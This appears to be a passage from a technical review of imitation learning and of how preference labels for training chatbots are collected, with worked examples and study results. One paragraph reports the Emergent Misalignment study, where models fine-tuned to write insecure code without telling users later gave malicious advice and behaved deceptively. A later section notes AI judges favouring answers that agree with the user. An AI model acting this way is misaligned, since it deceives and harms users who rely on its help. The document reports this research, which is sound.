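The guarantee is also weaker when the demonstrator's behavior varies, as people's does, because the learner's shortfall then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If every step earns a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², where H is the number of steps in the task. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general. If single actions make little difference to the final outcome, the number needed grows in proportion to H instead.

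They tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using trained AI systems as the demonstrators. They scaled the reward so that long and short tasks were worth the same, and found that the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In the Atari game, it shrank slightly as the task got longer.

### When actions are continuous

Unlike a chess move, which either matches the demonstrator's or doesn't, a joystick push can be off by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot learning such pushes will almost never match the demonstrator exactly. Its chance of departing from the demonstrator at some point in a run is therefore close to 100%, which makes the bound above useless. How well the robot does then depends on whether its small errors shrink or grow during the run.

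Suppose that a robot arm, left alone, halves any sideways error x at each step, and that a movement u adds to the result:

x_next = 0.5x + u

The demonstrator corrects an error x by applying u = −0.3x, which shrinks the error to a fifth of its size at each step. But the demonstrator hardly ever strays more than 0.01 mm from the line, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how to respond to an error, and the robot learns u = 0.6x. On the recorded data, this rule's corrections differ from the demonstrator's by at most 0.009 mm. When the robot acts for itself, each step multiplies the error by 1.1, so an error of 0.01 mm grows to about 14 cm after 100 steps.

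Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this kind of growth in error is sometimes unavoidable. Their main theorem assumes that the demonstrator and the machine are both smooth and predictable, and that the machine is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The learner does not know how the machine responds to commands. For some such tasks, any learner that produces a similarly simple policy makes errors when it acts that are exponentially larger than those achievable on the demonstrator's data.

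The proof uses two machines that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The right reaction for one makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not copy the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a task, Simchowitz and colleagues found that sending no commands, or random ones, eventually kept the machine closer to its proper path than any of the learned policies did.

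| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Ones the learner can match exactly, such as words | Continuous ones, such as forces |
| Demonstrator | Matches one of the policies available to the learner | Smooth, with the same action every time in the same state |
| Learned policy | Same parameters at every step | Smooth, reacting only to the current state, with any randomness the same in all states |
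| Growth of error with task length | None if the total reward is fixed | Exponential in the worst case |

The worst case may be uncommon. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, and the policy trained by imitation did no worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues themselves prove that plain behaviour cloning works when the demonstrator's runs are spread out enough. But if the machine is unstable by itself, errors can grow exponentially with every method that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary runs.

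Another solution for stable machines is action chunking, in which the robot chooses a sequence of movements and carries it out without reacting to what happens in between. In the example, the wrong reaction to x could no longer compound at every step, and the arm's own stability would have time to shrink the error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems.

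### Disturbances that show recovery

The demonstrator in the example was too precise for the recordings to reveal the robot's faulty rule. If something knocked the arm 5 mm to the side during a recording, the demonstrator would move it back by 1.5 mm, while the faulty rule would push it 3 mm further out. The rule's error would then be 4.5 mm instead of 0.009 mm, which is large enough for training to correct. The robot can therefore learn more about staying on course from one disturbed run than from many perfect ones.

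Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the demonstrator's movements during some of the recordings is enough to keep the robot's errors from growing exponentially, even if the robot is unstable by itself. They assume that the demonstrator can recover from disturbances. The noise does not have to target the robot's weaknesses, because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions in which errors would grow.

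Noise in the recorded action is less useful. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, separated the two kinds of noise by using scripted controllers as demonstrators. In some datasets they disturbed the system but not the controller's actions, so the recorded actions were still right for the situation. In others they added noise to the controller's actions, so the recordings contained wrong actions. They could match the noise levels so that both kinds of dataset covered equally varied situations.

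One study compared noise in the system with noise in the demonstrator's actions on two tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg with a simulated arm. Adding noise to the system usually improved the learned policy, though in the nut task too much noise spread the recordings too thinly. With a well-chosen amount of system noise, 50 recorded runs gave results close to those from 200. Noise in the actions was only moderately worse than noise in the system when there were many recordings, because random errors average out, but it was much worse when there were few.

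In the obstacle task, disturbing the system somewhat also made the policy far less sensitive to noise in the actions. A wider variety of situations can thus compensate for inconsistent actions, but Belkhale and colleagues warn against seeking variety for its own sake, because a demonstrator who acts erratically produces inconsistent actions along with the variety.

When a clumsy demonstrator scrapes a peg along the rim of a hole and then corrects the movement, the recording contains both a wrong action and an example of how to recover from it. We can't tell from theory alone whether the error or the recovery matters more to what the system learns.

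### Operators of mixed skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared good and clumsy operators on the same simulated tasks. The data and code are known as robomimic. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. For most tasks, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators also recorded 50 demonstrations each. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026), which uses the data as a harder test for a new method, notes that all of these demonstrations succeeded. The weaker operators were slower, missed grasps and moved less steadily.

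The table shows how often the robot succeeded after behaviour cloning with exact object positions as input instead of camera images. One version of the policy used only the current observation, and the other also used a memory of recent ones.

| Task | No memory, one expert | No memory, six operators | Memory, one expert | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
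| Move a can to a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

Policies succeeded less often on the harder tasks when they learned from six operators of mixed skill than when they learned from the expert, even though the six supplied 50% more demonstrations. Giving the policy memory removed most of this difference on the nut task. People pause and act on what they were doing a moment ago, so a policy that sees only the present may not be able to tell what comes next. Recent movements may also reveal which operator's habits the robot is following. Memory removed less of the difference when the robot worked from camera images. On the hammer task with images, the policy with memory succeeded 72% of the time after learning from the expert and 42% after learning from the six operators.

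Mandlekar and colleagues also trained on smaller groups of operators, which shows what happens when a team adds clumsy demonstrations to good ones. These are the success rates on the nut task:

| Demonstrations | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from the two experienced operators | 59% | 66% |
| The experienced 100 plus 100 from the adequate operators | 57% | 74% |
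| The experienced 100 plus 100 from the inexperienced operators | 47% | 73% |

The inexperienced operators' recordings made the simpler policy worse but improved the policy with memory about as much as the adequate operators' recordings did. Whether a clumsy demonstration is noise or useful data therefore depends partly on the policy being trained. Demonstration quality still mattered, since the policy with memory reached 84% with 200 demonstrations from the single expert.

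Failed demonstrations were more harmful. In a separate test on the can task, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, tossing the can outside the bin in the failures. Policies trained on this data by behaviour cloning succeeded 64% of the time without memory and 70% with it. A policy that copied the data perfectly would have succeeded half the time. Mandlekar and colleagues report the best result from each training run, which favours versions that happened to copy the successes more often.

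### What makes one person's recordings better

To compare the robomimic operators, Belkhale and colleagues measured how much actions varied in similar situations and how long the demonstrations were. The expert's rows below are based on 200 demonstrations and the others on 100.

| Task and operators | Success | Variation in actions | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, single expert | 58% | 0.073 | 150 |
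| Nut, experienced pair | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| Nut, adequate pair | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
| Nut, inexperienced pair | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |
| Can, single expert | 96% | 0.051 | 115 |
| Can, experienced pair | 56% | 0.066 | 140 |
| Can, adequate pair | 40% | 0.079 | 180 |
| Can, inexperienced pair | 22% | 0.063 | 300 |

Belkhale and colleagues conclude that inconsistent actions often go with lower success. The evidence is mixed, because the inexperienced pair of operators had the lowest variation on the nut task and by far the worst results. The researchers suspect that their measure missed the real inconsistency. It compares single actions, but these operators grasped different parts of the nut, a choice that affects many steps.

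Within each task, shorter demonstrations always went with higher success. Longer demonstrations give errors more time to compound, and Belkhale and colleagues prove a bound in which a mismatch at an early step counts for more than one near the end. But slow operators also hesitate and fumble, so we can't conclude from these eight rows that length itself does the harm. The variety of situations in the recordings did not predict success.

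### People compared with scripts

Even one skilled person is harder to copy than a scripted program. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built ALOHA, a pair of robot arms that a person controls by moving a smaller pair. For two simulated tasks, they collected 50 successful demonstrations from a scripted program and 50 from a person. Their learning method, ACT, predicts sequences of movements.

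| Task | Success after scripted demonstrations | Success after human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube from one arm to the other | 86% | 50% |
| Insert a peg into a socket in mid-air | 32% | 20% |

Several older methods did far worse, and the best of them fell from 27% to 1% success on the cube task when the demonstrations came from a person. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in what people do. Someone passing an object between two hands in mid-air has nothing to mark the spot, so the handover happens in a different place each time. None of these handovers is a mistake, because the grippers only need to meet without colliding, which the person does consistently. The learner has to work out from 50 examples that the exact location doesn't matter.

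Chunking raised ACT's success rate from 1% when it chose one movement at a time to 44% when it chose 100 at a time, averaged over both tasks and both kinds of demonstration. Success fell slightly with longer chunks, probably because the robot could no longer react to what was happening. A robot choosing one movement at a time may also get stuck in a pause, while a chunk can contain the whole pause. The full method, which allows for human inconsistency, copied people reliably on real arms. After 50 human demonstrations of each task, it opened a plastic bag 88% of the time and put a battery into a remote control 96% of the time.

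### Two good ways round an obstacle

Variation is most harmful when people solve a task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 10 cm to the left of a post and half steer 10 cm to the right. Many robot-learning methods predict a single movement and minimize the squared error. Predicting 10 cm to the left is exactly right for half the recordings and 20 cm off for the rest, so the average squared error is (0 + 400)/2 = 200. Predicting straight ahead is always 10 cm off, so the average is only 100. The robot therefore learns to steer straight ahead, which no demonstrator did, and hits the post.

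More recordings do not help, because the average is still straight ahead. A clear majority may not help either. If 70% of people go left, the average is 4 cm to the left, which still causes a collision if the post is more than 8 cm wide. The harm comes from modelling the demonstrations as one right movement plus random noise, which is a form of misspecification. The individual demonstrations contain no errors.

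One solution is a model that predicts a distribution with several peaks. The standard policy in the robomimic experiments mixes several bell curves, so it can give separate probabilities to moving left and moving right. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced this with a single predicted movement, success on the hammer task with six operators fell by a relative 58%.

ACT instead uses a second network during training, which condenses the recorded movements of each demonstration into a short code for its style. The policy receives this code, which reduces its need to average over styles. Removing the second network cut the success rate from 35.3% to 2% when the policy was trained on human demonstrations, but hardly changed it when the policy was trained on scripted ones. When the robot acts, ACT sets the code to zero, so it always produces the same movements in the same situation. Its advantage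 therefore cannot come from switching between several ways of doing the task.

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) popularized a more general approach. The model starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a sequence of movements. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so in principle the robot goes left on some runs and right on others, but never straight ahead.

Two later studies cast doubt on how much of this happens in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared such generative policies with ones that predict a single movement, using the same networks for both, on 28 common benchmarks. The two did about equally well except on a few tasks that needed high precision. In situations that seemed to offer a choice, the generative policies did not produce distinct groups of movements. If they had been choosing between left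 and right, averaging their samples would have made them fail much more often. But replacing each sampled movement with the average of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% on a block-pushing task called Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a difficult assembly task.

The likely reason is that real recordings rarely conflict directly. A robot's observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrations almost never pass through the same situation, so a policy can learn to go left from one position and right from another close by. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues instead attribute the generative policies' advantage to training with added noise and then refining the movement in steps. A policy that did this in two steps, without learning a distribution, performed about as well.

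Pan and colleagues also tested a dataset with no variety, made by recording a trained policy that always acted the same way. The generative policies' lead shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). They call this a slight narrowing, but the lead fell by more than half. Variety in the human recordings may therefore matter more than they suggest, although the new recordings may have been easier to learn from in other ways.

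Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, deliberately trained policies on conflicting demonstrations. In their version of Push-T, a T-shaped block starts exactly half a turn from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each batch of training data and trained ten diffusion policies from different random starting points. On average, a policy turned the block in its more common direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The more common direction differed between policies.

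A version of the diffusion method calculated directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, used both directions about equally, so the method itself does not cause the imbalance. Differences in the random numbers should have decided the direction, but the trained networks responded to them only 5.6% as strongly as the calculated version did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised this to about 45% by pairing each recorded movement with nearby random numbers during training, instead of arbitrary ones. In three tasks with two solutions each, the less common solution then appeared 6 to 15 times as often.

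Models that represent several actions therefore avoid the collision, which is the more dangerous half of the problem, but they may keep only one of the routes around the obstacle. This does no harm unless someone later blocks that route, in which case the robot fails. Keeping only one option could also matter when the data is noisy. If half the demonstrators use a good method and half use a poor one, this kind of training doesn't favour the good one, and chance may decide which the robot keeps.

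### Written demonstrations for language models

Language models give a separate probability to each possible next token, so a model that has seen both "yes" and "no" does not average them. Supervised fine-tuning also meets several of Foster and colleagues' conditions, since it minimizes the log loss and uses the same parameters for every token. In their small experiments with text generation, the copy's performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear than for the robot and the game.

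Suppose that some of the doctors who write answers to the ibuprofen question begin with "Yes" and the rest correctly begin with "Check with a pharmacist". After enough training, the model's probability of starting with "Yes" equals the share of doctors who did. What users see also depends on the temperature T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With s for the share of flawed examples, the flawed opening appears with probability

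s^(1/T) / (s^(1/T) + (1 − s)^(1/T))

| Share of flawed examples | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Always the most likely opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. It removes occasional slips and strengthens any mistake that most of them make. The calculation is simplest when the answers diverge at a single word. When a flaw can take many forms, each form is rarer, so a low temperature suppresses it more strongly.

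Long answers can also suffer from compounding error. If a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token, 39% of its 500-token answers will contain at least one. The harm depends on whether the model corrects the mistake later in the answer. People who write demonstrations usually fix their mistakes before submitting, so a polished answer, like a perfect run with the robot arm, may contain no example of recovery.

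Flawed examples can also affect behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, though not consistently. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A count of wrong answers would treat the two datasets as equally noisy, because the answers had the same flaw, but the changed requests gave an innocent reason for it. The models were also learning what kind of assistant would give such answers, which resembles inferring a goal from behaviour, even though they were trained only to copy.

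## Which ways of collecting comparisons help

A team that collects comparisons can ask several people about each pair of answers, give annotators stricter instructions, or discard the pairs they disagree on. Most tests of these practices measure only the labels or the reward model's accuracy. Few check how the final chatbot behaves, and those usually use another AI model as the judge.

### What a majority vote removes

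Suppose each annotator is wrong on 16% of pairs, the rate that 73% agreement implies if all pairs are equally hard and errors are independent. With e for the error rate, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

which is 6.9% for e = 0.16. Five votes bring it down to 3.2%, and seven to 1.5%.

The same 73% agreement could come from annotators who always get 46% of the pairs right and guess on the rest. The majority of three guesses is no more accurate than a single guess, so voting would leave their error rate at 27%.

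Voting doesn't remove a bias that all three annotators share. If they all wrongly prefer the answer that reassures the user about ibuprofen, so does the majority. If everyone is wrong on the same 10% of pairs and errs independently on 6.7% of the others, each person's error rate is still 16%. A majority vote of three then has an error rate of 11%, and adding more votes can't bring it below 10%.

A majority vote can strengthen a mild bias. If each annotator independently chooses the flattering answer 55% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 57% of the time, which widens the learned score gap from 0.20 to 0.30. With β = 0.1, the exponential solution raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 69%, compared with 45% without the vote.

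### More labels or more pairs

The number of comparisons needed to offset random errors grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so the value of a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)². At a 16% error rate, a single label is worth 0.46 of an error-free one, and a majority vote of three is worth 0.74. A budget of 3,000 labels is worth about 1,390 error-free labels if each goes to a new pair, but only about 740 if the team collects three votes on each of 1,000 pairs. At any error rate, a majority vote of three is worth at most 2.25 single labels.

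This calculation leaves out the cost of preparing new pairs. If preparing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as labelling it once, labelling each pair three times becomes the better use of the budget. At a 40% error rate, the threshold is only 0.7 times. Repeated labels therefore make most sense when pairs are expensive, for example because experts write the prompts, and when labels are very noisy. A team also needs some repeated labels to find out where annotators disagree.

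A team that wants a majority vote of three can save money by asking the third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts, and at a 16% error rate it reduces the average number of labels from 3 to 2.3. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a more elaborate version that stopped requesting labels for an image once confidence in the estimated label was high enough. With simulated annotators, it needed 2.75 labels per image, compared with 4.78 for the next most efficient method.

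*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested the trade-off directly by predicting how a panel of annotators would vote on emotion labels. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Repeated labels on the same item helped, but each helped less than the one before. In one dataset, an additional vote lowered the prediction loss by 0.583, and the next one lowered it by 0.221.

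New pairs help little if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set, and its reward model barely improved, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Random errors should largely average out over 12 million pairs, so the uncurated data probably contained systematic errors or taught the model nothing new. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

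Researchers also disagree about whether to combine repeated votes before training. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) trained classifiers on the same labels with and without first taking a majority vote, and the majority vote gave better results in every setting. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts from theory that majority labels make a model's probabilities less accurate as the number of votes grows. Both can be right, because a classifier only has to pick the likelier answer, while a reward model also has to learn how strongly people prefer it. If 80% of people prefer A, a majority of three prefers it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Training on majority labels therefore raises the learned score gap from 1.39 to 2.15 with three votes and 2.79 with five.

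Test data has different requirements. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that scoring a classifier against one rater per item is better than scoring it against a panel's majority, which gives a biased estimate of how well the classifier serves individual people. But the same few people should not rate all the items, because a strict rater is strict on every item and adding items does not cancel the strictness. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

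### HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) documented their collection rules unusually well in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and tested some of them. Nvidia hired Scale AI to show each pair of answers to three to five annotators. Each annotator rated both answers separately, chose one as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a reason. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

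The annotators' instructions ranked following the user's instructions first, then correctness, then formatting and clarity. Annotators had to search the internet when unsure of a fact and prefer an answer that challenged a false premise. If two answers tied on everything else, they had to choose the shorter one.

For each pair, the researchers then kept the three most similar judgments and rounded their average to a whole number on a scale from −3 to 3. They discarded 10% of pairs because those three judgments were more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

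Chance-corrected agreement was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying judgments and pairs with widely spread judgments, and to 0.878 after they removed the zeros. These increases are weak evidence of better labels, because keeping the most similar judgments raises agreement automatically. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping only the majority's choices would produce full agreement on random labels.

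The reward models are better evidence. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scored them on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 pairs. A model trained on the filtered labels scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when they put back the pairs with widely spread judgments, and to 92.3 when they also used every judgment instead of the closest three. One point is about 30 test pairs, and the researchers used this same test to pick the best version of each model, so the benefit of filtering is plausible but small. They did not test putting back the 22% of pairs whose judgments averaged zero.

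After a further adjustment to its weights, the best reward model scored 94.1, higher than any of the more than 140 models then on the public leaderboard. The researchers used it to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the chatbot's score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with one reinforcement learning algorithm, but only to 58.6 with another. The gain therefore depended heavily on the algorithm. It is unclear how much the filtering contributed, because there was no chatbot trained on unfiltered labels for comparison.

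### Strength of preference, ties and reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also tests whether it helps to record how strong each preference is. The researchers multiplied the usual loss on each pair by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for an ordinary one and 3 for a strong one. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. In chatbots trained with DPO, however, the same change raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test with an AI judge, only from 40.4% to 41.0%, well within the margin of error.

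Asking for a direct comparison made a bigger difference than recording how strong each preference was. The researchers also trained a chatbot on winners derived from separate ratings of the same answers. It won 32.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.4% for the chatbot trained on direct comparisons and 38.1% for the starting model.

Another way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested this with labels derived from AI judges' scores. Training on weak and strong preferences equally produced the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, about 8 points above the nearest existing method. Training more often on strong preferences was less accurate but produced better answers.

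There is less evidence on whether to let annotators mark ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of the labels in its version of MultiPref are ties, which it discards, as is common practice. Forcing a choice would keep those comparisons, but annotators with no preference would have to pick at random. These random labels pose the greatest risk for DPO on pairs with a single label. A comparison between allowing ties and forcing a choice would have to use the ties in training instead of discarding them.

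Training on annotators' written reasons did not improve the model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model to write the annotator's reason and then name the better answer, and another to name only the better answer. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second scored 90.0. Writing reasons may still make annotators more careful, but the project had no comparison group because every annotator wrote them.

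### Training, screening and instructions

Training can change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained people to judge by a particular standard, changed the question, or showed them extra information. The standards included total reward within a clip and regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Choices from people trained to judge by regret produced reward functions that performed well even when the learner wrongly assumed the total-reward standard. Such training addresses misspecification by bringing people's choices closer to the model the method assumes.

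Many teams also screen annotators by repeating some questions, which can catch carelessness but not a consistent bias. A team needs about 60 repeated pairs per annotator to distinguish someone who makes the same choice 85% of the time from someone who does so 70% of the time. With only 20 pairs, the margin of error on each rate would be 16 to 20 percentage points.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement by narrowing the question. *SoliReward* (2025) cites a project on judging videos, VisionReward, in which yes-or-no checklists produced about 89% agreement. That figure isn't comparable with agreement on which of two answers is better, because checklists can produce high agreement by chance. If 90% of the correct entries are "yes", two people who tick "yes" 90% of the time without looking will agree on 82% of them. Instructions also settle some disagreements by dictating the choice. Under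 the HelpSteer2 rule that the shorter answer wins a tie, the choices recorded for ties reflect the rule instead of the annotators' own tastes.

A team might also have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. This should help if shared mistakes lead judges to favour agreement, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. In HelpSteer2, the prompts came from people who had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and paid annotators judged the answers. Only 1.4% of the annotators' written reasons mentioned a match with the user's views or style. But the instructions also told annotators to favour correctness, and people may not notice or admit that they like agreement. A proper test would have both the prompt's writer and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers, though the stranger may not know what an ambiguous prompt meant.

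### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Suppose one annotator errs 10% of the time and two others err 30% of the time, all independently. The majority is wrong 13% of the time, so the first annotator alone would be more accurate.

It is hard to tell which annotators are reliable without an answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from 1979 to do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They start with a guess at the right verdict on each pair. They use these guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when A is better, when B is better and when the two tie, then use those rates to improve the guesses. They repeat both steps until the estimates settle. Finally, they drop the pairs whose most probable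 verdict is a tie and weight the rest by how much reliable annotators agree on them.

The researchers applied this to every combination of two datasets (MultiPref and HelpSteer2), two starting models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and three training methods. It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 cases compared with a simple vote, with a median gain of 2.4 points. On Arena-Hard, it helped in 10 of the 12. Some of the largest gains were for a training method that had gone badly wrong with the simple vote.

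Most of the benefit probably comes from choosing the verdicts, since the weights are mild. A pair on which reliable annotators split evenly gets a weight of 0.50, and a unanimous pair gets 0.88. In one test, the win rate was 37.5% without weights and 38.3% with these mild ones. When an even split got a weight of zero, the win rate was 35.5%, no better than with the simple vote.

The new method also classified more pairs as ties, 29% instead of 12% in MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2, so part of the gain may come from dropping those pairs. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs about which annotators felt least confident, the gain was 0.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the full method. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all labels in the same position as one person's, which makes the estimates for that dataset hard to interpret.

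Reliability scores are also a poor basis for dismissing annotators. In MultiPref, most of the annotators with the lowest scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate reliability during training and can use pairs with only one label. With p for the probability that the recorded winner is really better, according to the model in training, and η for the annotator's reliability, the chance that the label is correct is

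w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If η is 0.8 but the model gives the recorded winner only a 10% chance, w is 0.31, and training favours the recorded loser. The researchers report gains of up to 7 points on AlpacaEval 2. They prove that the method finds each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct. But if the model shares a bias with most annotators, the method may reverse the labels of the few who don't.

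### Sorting pairs by strength of preference

Reward models can also help find suspect labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and measured the strength of each preference by the average score gap between the recorded winner and loser. In about 25% of the pairs, the recorded loser had the higher average score, even though the models had been trained on those labels. In one of these pairs, "That's a tough one" was labeled better than a detailed answer to a question about how to study for a test.

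The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next 20% did no better than chance. The remaining 60% of pairs were useful, although training on the strongest tenth alone led to overfitting.

This does not prove that the weakest labels were wrong, because the researchers selected them for contradicting the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained on them would be expected to fail a test that follows that pattern. A comparison with GPT-4 is more informative. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 96% of the held-out pairs with the strongest preferences, 54% of those with a gap near zero, and 16% of those with the most negative gap. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reverse the suspect labels or replace them with probabilities instead of discarding weak pairs,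 and they report more stable training and better chatbots.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, drop pairs in which neither response is strongly preferred. They argue that a single label misrepresents a close pair, and that collecting repeated labels is too expensive. Estimating a preference near 50% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels. They report that filtering improved the final chatbots, as judged by GPT-4. They also report higher "calibrated accuracy", but this is the accuracy predicted by the reward model's own score gaps, so it partly measures the model's confidence.

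### Choosing which pairs to label

A team can also avoid close pairs before paying for labels, but clearer is not always better. Suppose a reward model has to learn how much annotators care about accuracy, and two answers differ only in that. If the score gap between them is z, the information in one label is proportional to

z² · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

This information is zero for identical answers. It peaks at z = 2.4, where annotators pick the better answer 92% of the time. A pair at that peak is about seven times as informative as one where they pick the better answer 62% of the time. When they are right 99% of the time, the information is half its peak value, because the label is almost certain in advance.

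*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes comparing answers to different prompts. It proves that, under certain conditions, these answers differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes labels more accurate. But the reward model may learn which prompts are easy to answer well, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

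*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted gaps were more useful for training. This appears to contradict the advice to choose clear pairs, but a small predicted gap means that the current model scores the two options about equally, and the true gap may be wide. The study also used a simulated judge and did not account for people finding close pairs harder to judge. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chose pairs with formulas from the statistical theory of experimental design, which gave more stable results than other selection methods. Retraining after every small batch of labels helped further.

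### AI judges as annotators

AI judges are cheap and consistent, but their errors are often systematic. They tend to favour long answers and answers that agree with the user, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models from 2023. They found that human annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%.

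Using an AI judge to label test pairs can also bias the results. The best HelpSteer2 reward model scored within about 2 points of a leading competitor on difficult RewardBench pairs labeled by humans, but 11 to 19 points behind it on those labeled by GPT-4. The competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgments, so it had probably learned to match GPT-4's labels.

People can correct some of these errors. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI model labels the data, a separate check flags suspect labels, and people review those. If the AI mislabels 15% of items, people using a perfect check would need to review only those items. Real checks miss some errors, so the researchers let people review a further 10% of the data. On four of six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed almost as well as models trained on fully human labels.

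Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Both kinds of label exist for the small set, so the difference between them reveals the AI's bias. The correction is itself noisy when human labels are few, so the researchers apply only part of it. With n for the number of human labels in a training step, B for the size of the AI's bias, and S for the variation in human labels that the AI's labels cannot explain, the best share to apply is

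B² / (B² + S/n)

If B² is a thousandth of S, the share is 9% with 100 human labels, 50% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. A team with very few human labels should therefore accept some of the AI's bias. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier correction methods gave. Their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, whose original labels came from GPT-4, so the experiment is weak evidence about correcting an AI judge toward human opinion.

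### The tests compared

The studies above include no controlled test of allowing ties, screening by repeated questions, or separating prompt writers from judges. The table gives the main result for each of the other practices.

| Practice | Tested against | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items instead of repeated labels | Same budget on fewer items | Prediction of emotion labels | Better in 15 of 15 settings |
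| Recording strength | Same choices without strength | Reward-model accuracy | 92.7 against 91.5 |
| Recording strength | Same choices without strength | Final model, AI judge | No clear difference |
| Written reasons | Bare choices | Reward-model accuracy | 88.1 against 90.0 |
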